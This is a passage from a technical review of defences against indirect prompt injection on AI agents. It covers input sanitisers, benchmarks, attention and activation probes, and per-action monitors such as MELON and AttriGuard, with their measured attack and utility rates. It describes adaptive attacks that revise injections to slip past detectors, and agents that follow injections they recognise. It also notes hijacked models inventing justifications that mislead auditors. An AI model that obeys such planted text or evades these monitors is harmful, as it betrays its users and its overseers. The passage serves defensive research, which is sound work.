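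On AgentDojo, none of the four standard attacks succeeded in more than 1.2% of cases with DataFilter, and utility without an attack fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Under the two strongest attacks, agents completed about 72% of the users' tasks with the filter and 46% without it. This is the main advantage of stripping over blocking. For GPT-5.1, the filter added about 4% to the cost and running time. (This is the tool that Copty and colleagues later compared with their intent profile.)

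DataFilter works poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers have to extract a short version of the request. *PISanitizer* (2025), which presents a competing sanitizer, notes that DataFilter is also designed mainly for short incoming texts. Like SecAlign, DataFilter doesn't suit requests such as "do what the email asks".

An attacker who could repeatedly revise the injection still succeeded against DataFilter in 83% of cases, compared with 94% against PromptGuard and 100% without a defence. DataFilter uses the user's request to help decide what is relevant, and some of the successful injections looked relevant because they posed as a necessary step in the user's task.

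### DataSentinel's secret key

DataSentinel tests what a text does to a model instead of classifying its wording. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, built on an existing method called known-answer detection. The scanner tells a separate detection model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the model's output, something in the text has probably distracted the model from its instruction:

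*x* is contaminated ⇔ *k* ∉ *g*(*s*, *x*)

In this rule, *k* is the key, *s* is the instruction to repeat it, *x* is the incoming text and *g* is the detection model's output. The attacker can know how the method works but not which key the scanner has drawn.

An ordinary model can sometimes repeat the key even though the text contains an injection, and the scanner then misses the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be more easily distracted by injections, while still repeating the key when the text is clean. The training minimises:

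−ℓ( *k*, *g*(*s*, *x*_c) ) + β ℓ( *k*, *g*(*s*, *x*_t) )

The function ℓ measures how far the output is from the key, *x*_c is text with an injection, *x*_t is clean text, and β balances the two aims. Between rounds, an automated attacker revises the injections to evade the current detector but still work on the model it protects. The detector then trains on these harder cases.

In the researchers' own tests, which covered seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarisation, DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. It also missed at most 6% of attacks adapted to it, except when the user's task and the attacker's task were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. An attacker who wants a different answer to the same question does not need to introduce a new task, only text that pushes the answer the other way. The detection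 model may still be able to repeat the key after reading such text.

DataSentinel did much worse when Wang and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo. It lowered the success rate of the strongest attacks only from about 42% to 37%, while utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 36.6%. They may have been biased because DataSentinel competes with their own filter, but the gap is very large. A likely reason is that AgentDojo's emails and files contain legitimate instructions, which also distract a model trained to be easily distracted.

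### BrowseSafe++

Most of these results come from attacks that researchers wrote. BrowseSafe++, published in October 2026, draws mainly on injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether the injection is present, so a detector can't score well by learning which topics or layouts attacked pages tend to have. The injection comes from a live site in 32,187 pairs and from an earlier version of the benchmark in the rest. Chen and colleagues kept the injections unchanged and rewrote the surrounding pages to remove private information.

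The pages represent twelve kinds of site. News and blogs make up 31%, shared documents 17% and forums 14%. The others are video sites, web apps, social profiles, code repositories, marketplaces, email, social feeds, search results and checkout pages. Checkout pages, where an injection could do immediate financial damage, account for only 183 pairs. The pages are in dozens of languages, but 89% of the injections include English. In almost a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language.

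Agents see web pages in different forms, so the benchmark supplies each page as HTML, as simplified Markdown text, as a screenshot and as an accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers provide for screen readers. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen existing models as judges on the three text views. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. The table shows the share of attacks caught, calculated from their accuracy figures, followed by the share of harmless pages wrongly flagged.

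| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 66.9% | 94% / 68.7% | 98% / 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 1.4% | 16% / 6.5% | 14% / 4.7% |

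GPT-6 Astra, the general model with the highest F1, flagged about one harmless page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer harmless pages but missed at least a fifth of the attacks. On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93% of attacks and flagged 6.1% of harmless pages. The best general model tested on screenshots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught about 83% of attacks and flagged 28.1% of harmless pages. On text, BrowseSafe-Guard cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

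The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection as the test pages, while the general models received only a written detection policy. Most of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company, and were testing their own detector. The detector's lead may shrink on new attacks, and the number of distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal in the live injections grew from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026.

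The form in which a model sees a page affects whether it detects an injection, even when every form contains the whole injection. GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single view, but 88% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. Combining views this way would probably also produce more false alarms.

All the detection rates are probably too high for attacks in general, because the benchmark leaves out live pages whose injections were missed during selection. To be included, a live page first had to be flagged by an existing classifier or one of 25 keyword patterns. Three language models then voted twice each on whether it contained an injection, and at least four of the six votes had to be yes. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models, so its detection rate is especially suspect. Only 5.3% of about 1.09 million candidate pages passed the vote, which suggests that the first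 filters were usually wrong.

Recognising an injection did not always stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen of the models the same pages as part of a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model at least partly followed an injection, it had identified that injection as an attack when asked in a separate test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. This supports making detection a separate step, because an agent working on a task may follow an injection that it would recognise if asked.

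### When the attacker can revise

In the adaptive part of BrowseSafe++, an automated attacker starts with an injection from the benchmark and revises it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. Chen and colleagues ran this against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks. After revision, success rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Attacks meant to change stored data succeeded much less often against Sonnet 5 (8%) and GPT-5.5 (29%) than attacks meant to corrupt the agent's answer.

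They then repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard screening the Markdown version of each page:

| Measure | Without the scanner | With the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| The same, for goals that change stored data | 82.1% | 66.7% |
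| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The scanner blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but after the automated attacker revised them, 848 of the 862 successful attacks were on pages the scanner had passed. Scanning raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17 (counting failed searches as 64), but most attacks still succeeded eventually. A real attacker would usually see less of the agent's behaviour than the automated one did, so the 64-attempt figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

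### Attacks without an explicit instruction

About 96% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are explicit, so the benchmark gives little evidence about subtler ones. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on web agents by Liu, Xu and colleagues, compared existing detectors on both kinds. Some detectors found explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy but largely failed on attacks without them.

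Injected instructions are harder to detect when they lack the usual attack vocabulary. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own pattern-matching scanner on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks. It caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle injections without override keywords. Pattern matching is a crude method, so a language model would probably catch more of the subtle injections.

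Munirathinam also built a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. It scored a perfect F1 on documents he had generated for the purpose, but zero on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. A scanner's results on its developer's own data may therefore be a very poor predictor of its performance on other data.

### What text alone can settle

A scanner can often tell from the text alone that a passage addresses an AI agent, claims a system administrator's authority, or imitates a message from the user. Any of these on a recipe blog is a good reason for suspicion. Most known injections on the web are still crude enough for these signs to be useful, but attacks are so rare that many alarms will be false.

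If an outsider adds an instruction to delete files to a user's to-do list, a scanner cannot pick it out, because the text does not show who wrote each item. Telling the scanner that the user asked the agent to work through the list would only make the added item look more legitimate.

A scanner also can't determine whether a claim in the text is true, and a false claim can mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. The scanner's result doesn't predict what the agent will do after reading the text, so some researchers look for signs of redirection in the model's attention and activations.

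## Reading signs of injection inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. These intermediate values are called activations. Detectors often read the activations of the prompt's last token, because the model uses them to choose the first word of its response.

Attention lets a token take in information from earlier text. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head puts 0.7 of the last token's weight on the user's request and 0.3 on an email, the head draws mostly on the request.

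A linear probe is a small classifier that reads such numbers:

*p* = σ( *w* · *h* + *b* )

Here *h* is the list of activations or attention values, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. A high score shows that the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of example, but it doesn't show which difference the probe uses.

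### TaskTracker's before-and-after comparison

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, built TaskTracker to detect a change in the model's internal state when it reads outside text. TaskTracker records the last token's activations after the model has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the retrieved text. Both times, the prompt asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but the recording takes place before it answers. The probe reads the difference:

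Δ = *h*(request and retrieved text) − *h*(request)

Because each request serves as its own baseline, one probe can cover many different tasks.

The researchers trained the probe on encyclopedia paragraphs with and without an inserted instruction, such as an unrelated trivia question. None of the training instructions were attacks, but the test set included jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks. For each of six models, a probe on at least one layer reached an AUROC above 0.99.

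A probe could achieve this by detecting a sudden change of subject. To check, the researchers inserted a second question about the same paragraph and compared it with harmless text that contained the same question as ordinary prose. On the small model Phi-3, probes on two early layers scored only about 0.6, but those on three later layers scored at least 0.989. The later layers evidently carry information about whether a sentence is a command, even when the sentence is on topic.

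TaskTracker responds to an injection's presence more than to its success. A related version measures the distance between the two internal states, which was about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. But the distance depends on how the model has been told to treat the text. When one model summarised harmless chat logs, a firm instruction to ignore any requests in them cut the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean text. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the activations capture the meaning of a task or just the structure of the text.

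### Attention Tracker and the distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker* (2024), Hung and colleagues describe a "distraction effect", in which some heads shift attention from the user's instruction to an injected one. Their detector gives each head a focus score:

focus = *A*(request) / ( *A*(request) + *A*(outside text) )

*A* is the total attention that the last token pays to a passage. The detector averages the scores of the heads most prone to distraction and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. To find these heads, it compares a small set of harmless and attacked examples. A head qualifies if its average focus, μ, falls far enough under attack relative to its usual variation, σ:

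μ_harmless − 4σ_harmless > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

Hung and colleagues call the method training-free because it needs no existing injection dataset, and they select the heads with synthetic examples. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested whether heads chosen this way also work for agents. They compared Attention Tracker with AttnDA, their own version, which uses every head and gives more weight to those that separate attacks from harmless text more clearly. The table shows average AUROC over five models:

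| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on synthetic examples | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on the same benchmark | AttnDA, trained on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short single prompts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Attacks on an email assistant | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker was barely better than chance on AgentDojo, where the tool results are long and structured. In the model that Kawasaki and Lee examined most closely, about 42% of the heads attended more to the user's request when an injection was present. Attention Tracker does not use these heads because it detects only falls in attention, whereas AttnDA can use changes in either direction.

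AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo is uncertain because it comes from only 51 examples, split between training and testing. The 95% interval is 0.84 to 1.00. When AttnDA was trained on the other benchmarks, it scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from agents much like the one it wants to protect.

### Five methods on the same attacks

None of these tests separates the attacks that worked from those that failed. Gupta and Tembey (2026) made that distinction in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which tested five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless controls, all with a trusted task followed by a block of outside content. Another model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged each response twice, and a third pass settled disagreements and unclear cases. An attack counted as successful only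 if the response did what the attacker wanted, so quoting or refusing the injected instruction did not count. 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

The comparison included Attention Tracker and four methods that read activations:

- PIShield trains a linear probe on the last prompt token, using the layer that best separates clean prompts from injected ones.
- The exposure probe, from Dong and colleagues, reads the model's state just before it responds. Its training labels record whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next.
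- The role probe, from Ye and colleagues, estimates whether the model represents a passage as a system message, a user message or a tool result. Gupta and Tembey used it to measure how closely the outside text resembled a system message.
- J-lens, an interpretability method from Anthropic, translates activations into words the model might be about to use. A probe then looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud".

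The researchers calculated one AUROC for successful attacks and another for failed ones, each against the same harmless controls:

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
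| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at detecting successful attacks on both Qwen and Gemma, while J-lens and PIShield were better at detecting failed ones. A single overall score does not show this difference. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma, while PIShield's was 0.793 and 0.935. An operator choosing a detector for Gemma by overall score would have picked PIShield, although Attention Tracker was better at detecting successful attacks.

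Gupta and Tembey explain the pattern by distinguishing recognition from influence. A blatant injection leaves a clear trace that something is wrong, which PIShield can detect, but the model can also reject it more easily. To follow an injection, the model has to use the outside text when it forms its response, and Attention Tracker measures something close to this. Earlier work by Ye and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. In their agent trials, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the injected text scored lowest on the role probe for resembling a user message, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

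However, the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so they may have differed in length, wording or source as well as in whether they influenced the model. The researchers also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions to get more successes. These versions had text added at the end, where it might attract attention because of its position. They made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Attention Tracker's gap was about 0.25 on both models, so the strengthened versions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

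The researchers also had to adapt the methods to a common format. They trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo conversations but applied it to single prompts. Their version of J-lens reads the first 20 tokens of the response, so it can't prevent a response from starting. The scores therefore don't reliably show which method is best in its intended setting.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

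A model can recognise an injection without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns by a Qwen3-8B agent, each containing an injection that the exposure probe had flagged. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did not defend against it. In another 30.9%, it did not discuss the risk at all. This agrees with the BrowseSafe++ results, in which models often followed injections that they had identified as attacks when asked separately.

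*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates essentially the same ratio as Attention Tracker's focus score, but for every attention head. It trains one probe to detect whether a prompt contains an injection and another to predict whether the injection succeeds. The first is trained on clean and attacked prompts, and the second only on attacked prompts, labelled by whether the model obeyed the injection. BASIS refuses a prompt only if both probes' scores exceed their thresholds.

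The presence probe separated clean from attacked prompts perfectly on six models. But its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an average AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the success probe. The two probes also relied on different heads. On Qwen3-8B, about ten heads were enough to detect an injection, whereas the success probe typically used 100 to 300.

The second probe prevents many needless refusals. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified text as positive or negative, with no special protection in the prompt, and resisted 322 of 500 attacks. A detector that checks only whether an injection is present would have refused all 322 of those prompts, even though the model would have done the user's task correctly. BASIS refused only 12.4% of them and let 1.6% of all attacks succeed. The improvement seems to come mainly from training on attack outcomes, because a single probe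 trained to predict attack success on all the prompts did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.949.

Letting a failed injection through is riskier in an agent than in these tests, where the model gave a single response, because the injected text stays in the agent's trajectory.

BASIS also casts doubt on the idea that attention mainly reveals influence. Qin and colleagues ran Attention Tracker on the same data, and it detected injections almost perfectly, even with well-protected prompts where all 500 attacks failed. But it scored below 0.7 on Gupta and Tembey's failed attacks. The two studies used different attacks and prompt formats, which appear to matter at least as much as the internal feature a detector reads.

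### Instructions that fit the task

Agents should follow some instructions in outside text, such as a grammar tool's advice to a writing agent to use the active voice. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts incoming text into three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the task, text with an instruction that fits it, and text with no instruction.

Attention Tracker and BASIS measure how the last token of the prompt divides its attention between the request and the outside text. AlignSentinel instead measures how much attention each token of the outside text gives to each token of the user's request, across all layers and heads. A simple version averages these values before classifying them. A more accurate version first passes each pair of tokens through a small neural network, so that averaging is less likely to hide a few unusual pairs.

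Jia and colleagues tested the detectors on simulated tool results from eight fields, such as coding and shopping, with Qwen3-8B as the model. On average, TaskTracker wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless results and missed 24% of attacks, even after retraining on the new data. Attention Tracker wrongly flagged about 9% and missed 15%. The better version of AlignSentinel had error rates of at most 1% in every field.

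These results are probably too favourable, because GPT-4o generated both the training and the test data, though for different agents. Some of the attacks contained only an injected instruction and no answer to the user's request, so a classifier could spot them without learning whether an instruction conflicts with the task. However, AlignSentinel also performed well on IHEval, an outside benchmark with both fitting and conflicting instructions, where the better version made almost no errors on tool results.

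The three classes still don't distinguish instructions by who wrote them, so a detector that works as intended would not flag the deletion instruction that an outsider slips into a user's to-do list.

### What a probe may have learned instead

Researchers often make attacked examples by inserting a sentence into harmless text. This makes the attacked texts longer on average, so a probe could score well by measuring length. It could also learn where the added sentence usually appears, or which dataset an example comes from.

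Gupta and Tembey cite two studies from 2026 that found such shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin showed that activation probes can rely on which dataset an example comes from, and that their performance drops substantially on a dataset left out of training. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang examined a probe for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They found that length, position or visual appearance could explain the probe's high score, so the score does not prove that it detected malicious meaning. Their study covered only one underlying model.

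Kawasaki and Lee saw the same kind of failure when they trained ordinary probes on the activations of each model's last layer. A probe trained on the email attacks scored 0.99 on new examples from the same benchmark, but between 0.54 and 0.59 on the other three. The average across all pairs of different benchmarks was 0.58. Attention-based detectors transferred better, at 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. But a more complex variant of AttnDA, which also modelled how the heads in each layer vary together, scored 0.98 on AgentDojo and only 0.26 on InjecAgent. A score that far below 0.5 means it usually ranked harmless text as more suspicious than the attacks.

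TaskTracker's test set included longer source texts so that the probe could not identify attacks by length alone. On a private collection of about 13,000 examples, including emails, code and documents in several languages, the probe had an AUROC of 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than patterns specific to its training set, though it was less accurate on new kinds of text.

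### Attackers who can see the scores

The attackers in Gupta and Tembey's comparison could not see the detectors' scores. When the researchers strengthened an attack, they checked only whether the target model obeyed it, so the results do not show how well the five methods would detect attacks designed to evade them.

To test TaskTracker, Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote two kinds of injection by hand that were meant to make the model's internal state look more normal. One presented the injected task as part of the user's, and the other told the model to lie about its new instructions. Neither worked, but the test was weak because it covered only two fixed strategies.

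Qin and colleagues gave an automated attacker access to BASIS's scores and had it revise injections against Qwen3-8B. When the attacker used the model's gradients to evade the success probe, BASIS caught 73.3% of the attacks that would have worked, compared with 94.0% for ordinary attacks. Of all the attacks revised this way, 24% succeeded despite the defence, compared with 0.6% of ordinary attacks. The other three combinations of search method and target probe produced no successful attacks, but each was tested with only 50.

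AlignSentinel appears to have held up better. Jia and colleagues also used a gradient search to revise attacks so that they would both make the model give the attacker's answer and evade the detector. AlignSentinel missed 5% to 8% of the revised attacks on three models, up from zero before revision. But without a defence, the revised attacks worked only 17% to 20% of the time, down from 41% to 49%. Evading detection may weaken an attack, as the researchers suggest, or the search may have been too short, at 50 steps per attack. The BASIS result supports the second explanation, since the revised attacks there still worked 90% of the time without a defence.

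### Access to the model

All of these methods require access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can record activations and attention, but one that uses a closed model through an API normally receives only text and has to rely on the provider. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest running a second, smaller model just for detection, but they have not tested this. The probe would measure how the second model reacts to the text, and the main model might respond differently to the same injection.

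Reading attention can also take a lot of memory. Fast software for running models avoids storing the full attention pattern, which contains a value for every pair of tokens in every head. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests with a prompt of 2,048 tokens, storing it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 gigabytes for a probe on activations. The memory needed grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, so they had to leave out two of AgentDojo's four workplaces. Attention Tracker needs only the last token's share of the pattern, so better software could avoid most of this memory use, but Kawasaki and Lee have not built it.

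## Checking each action against the user's task

Several monitors check each tool call before it runs, which operators can do without access to the model's internals. Because attackers can word an instruction in countless ways, these monitors mostly ignore the wording of incoming text and check whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. Some use a language model to judge the action against the user's request. Others work out what the agent would do under cleaner conditions and compare that with the action it is about to take.

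### Task Shield

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) requires every instruction that an agent acts on to contribute to something the user asked for. An instruction can fail this test without being harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer contains an instruction to give recipes and costs for every dish. Following that instruction would do little damage, but it fails the test because it does not contribute to the user's request.

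Task Shield processes the conversation one message at a time:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's message, including implicit ones, and adds them to a list of the user's goals.
2. The model also extracts the instructions in each tool result and in each of the agent's own messages.
3. It scores each of these instructions, and each tool call the agent proposes, against every goal on the list. A direct contribution scores 1, a useful intermediate step scores something lower, and no contribution scores 0.
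4. Software adds up the scores. An instruction or tool call with a total of 0 counts as misaligned.
5. Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call and tells the agent why, so that it can try again. If a tool result contains a misaligned instruction, the agent receives the result with a warning and a reminder of the user's goals.

For an instruction or call *e* and goals *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the rule is:

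*e* is misaligned ⇔ Σⱼ *c*(*e*, *t*ⱼ) = 0

Here *c* is the contribution score. If a user asks the agent to book a meeting room, a call that looks up free rooms scores highly even though it books nothing. The rule is lenient, because a score of 0.1 against one goal out of five is enough to pass. This leaves the agent free to explore, but one score that is too high can let an attack through.

For each tool call, the judge model receives the tool's name and arguments, the user's goals and much of the conversation so far. The conversation includes earlier tool results, so any text planted in them reaches the judge as well as the agent. To address this, the judge's prompt includes only a warning that information from tools may be untrustworthy.

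Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both agent and judge. The success rate of the strongest attack fell from 47.7% to 2.1%, and utility under that attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. Utility without an attack rose from 69.1% to 73.2%, but this difference of four tasks could be due to chance because each task ran only once. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 27.2% to 2.2% and utility without an attack stayed at 68.0%.

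The number of added model calls depends on how many instructions the agent encounters. Each message needs one call to extract its instructions, and each instruction or tool call needs another to score it. A tool result with ten instructions would add eleven calls. The researchers did not report the total cost, but wrote that the expense had restricted them to one benchmark and one family of models.

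### AlignmentCheck

AlignmentCheck audits the whole run. It is part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security software for agents, and *LlamaFirewall* (2025) presents it as the first open-source tool to audit a model's reasoning in real time as a defence against injection. The audit has four steps:

1. The agent's software records a trace of the conversation, including the user's request and the agent's reasoning and actions.
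2. A second language model receives the trace, along with a prompt that contains a few worked examples.
3. This auditor compares what the agent has done and plans to do with the user's stated objective.
4. If the difference suggests that someone has redirected the agent, the auditor flags the trace.

According to Meta's *Alignment Check* documentation, the auditor considers the entire trace, so it could in principle connect steps that look harmless separately. Each audit needs at least one extra model call, and the call gets longer as the trace grows. Meta describes the checks as "still experimental". Copty and colleagues compared AlignmentCheck with the intent profile only on finished runs, so their result does not show how many attacks it would have stopped in time.

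An auditor that reads the agent's reasoning may be misled by it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hijacked model can invent a justification for its actions, and that an attacker can supply a reason that makes an action look necessary for the task. An auditor that checks only whether the action is plausible might accept either one. The same risk applies to RETA, in which He, Wang and colleagues train the agent to check its own actions against the user's task.

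### MELON and the masked request

Comparing two runs avoids having to judge plausibility. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, observed that a hijacked agent's next action depends heavily on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. For a request *u*, earlier actions *A*, tool results *O* and next action *a*, a successful attack gives:

P(*a* | *u*, *A*, *O*) ≈ P(*a* | *O*)

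MELON tests for this by hiding the request and checking whether the agent would still do the same thing. At each step:

1. The agent reads the latest tool results and proposes its next tool calls.
2. The same model receives all the tool results again in a masked run, without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. A neutral prompt tells it to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
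3. MELON saves any tool calls from the masked run and keeps them for later steps.
4. Software turns every call into a short description, and an embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that MELON can measure how similar two calls are.
5. If a proposed call and a saved call have a similarity above 0.8, MELON stops the agent. Otherwise the proposed call goes ahead.

MELON keeps the saved calls because the two runs may follow the planted instruction at different times. The real agent may finish the user's task first, while the masked run has no other task and follows the instruction at once. When Zhu and colleagues compared only calls from the same step, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 0.95% to 1.75%. It rose to 17.3% when they also compared the text that accompanied the calls, because the two runs often explain the same action in different words.

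A simpler monitor would raise an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool. But many injections fail, and this monitor would then stop an agent that was still working on the user's task.

The table shows results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The attack figures are averages over four fixed attacks.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
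| MELON | 0.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| MELON, with the user's request repeated | 0.3% | 68.7% | 76.3% |

MELON reduces utility under attack because it ends the whole run when it finds a match, which leaves the user's task unfinished. Repeating the user's request after each tool result helps because the agent then follows fewer injections.

The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls, but it can happen at the same time as the real run, so it adds proportionally less delay.

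Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal, such as persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, needed only text, and MELON checks only tool calls. In ten others, the real agent reused information it already had, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again, so the calls did not match.

The researchers describe a version of MELON with a mathematical guarantee. It uses *n* masked runs with different neutral prompts and averages their similarity to the proposed action. If harmless actions have an expected similarity μ below the threshold θ, then:

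P(false alarm) ≤ exp( −2*n*(θ − μ)² )

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and 100 masked runs, the bound is about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018, which does not follow from its formula.) With one masked run, as in the main experiments, the bound is 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula also assumes that the runs make independent errors, but they all use the same model and the same text. If a harmless document causes an error in one run, it will probably cause errors in others too.

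### AttriGuard and the weakened data

AttriGuard reverses MELON's test. It keeps the user's request, weakens the influence of the outside text, and blocks actions that then disappear. He and colleagues define the influence of the tool results on a call *c* as:

*CE*(*c*) = log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

Here *p* is the probability that the agent proposes the call after reading the original results, and *p*₀ is the probability when the results still provide information but can no longer direct the agent. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the influence is 0.06. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.03, the influence is 3.4, and the outside text probably caused the call.

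An operator can't usually obtain these probabilities through an API, so AttriGuard checks whether the call appears again in a second run:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls.
2. A second language model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and commands into reports of what the text says. A stronger setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
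3. The agent's own model receives the user's request, the actions the agent has really taken so far and the rewritten results. It then proposes the next step in what the researchers call a shadow run.
4. AttriGuard looks for each original call in the shadow run. It blocks the call if the shadow run did not use that tool, and allows it if the tool and arguments are the same. If only the arguments differ, a language model compares the two versions with the user's request and decides.
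5. In place of a blocked call's result, the agent receives a warning and a reminder to continue with the user's task.

The shadow run repeats the agent's real history because two independent runs would gradually diverge, even without an attack. AttriGuard lets the real agent keep the original text because rewriting can remove details it needs. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, an agent that worked only from the rewritten text completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% under ordinary AttriGuard.

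More rewriting also stopped more attacks. When the second model only turned structured data into sentences, 12.2% of attacks succeeded, but none did when it also rewrote commands as reports.

He et al. compared AttriGuard with other defences on AgentDojo, using four fixed attacks. The times are averages for one attack and include any extra model calls.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: attack success | Utility without attack | Time | Llama 3.3 70B: attack success | Utility without attack | Time |
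|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11 s | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14 s |
| MELON | 0.3% | 54.3% | 17 s | 10.5% | 54.3% | 29 s |
| CaMeL | 0% | 38.0% | 165 s | 0% | 37.0% | 105 s |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 67.4% | 32 s | 0% | 54.3% | 41 s |

AttriGuard stopped as many attacks as CaMeL, which plans before it reads untrusted data, and let the agent complete far more of the harmless tasks. Gemini completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it, which blocking calls alone cannot explain. AttriGuard's instruction to issue independent calls together may have helped, and results varied somewhat between runs.

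MELON did much worse on Llama here than in its developers' tests, where only 1.3% of attacks succeeded against the same model. The two teams used partly different attacks, and He and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Even so, MELON's protection seems to depend a good deal on the model and the test conditions.

AttriGuard's attack success rates of zero apply to 882 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. The researchers excluded attacks that need only text and tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine an action the attacker wants. AttriGuard is also weaker on long tasks, because every legitimate tool call has to pass the comparison. On the travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls, Llama's utility without an attack fell by about 20%.

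Each step that proposes a tool call needs a shadow run, at least one call to rewrite new tool results, and sometimes a call to compare arguments. Llama's input grew from about 22,800 to 45,400 tokens per case, not counting the second model's tokens.

### PlanGuard and the expected actions

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, derive the comparison from the user's instruction alone:

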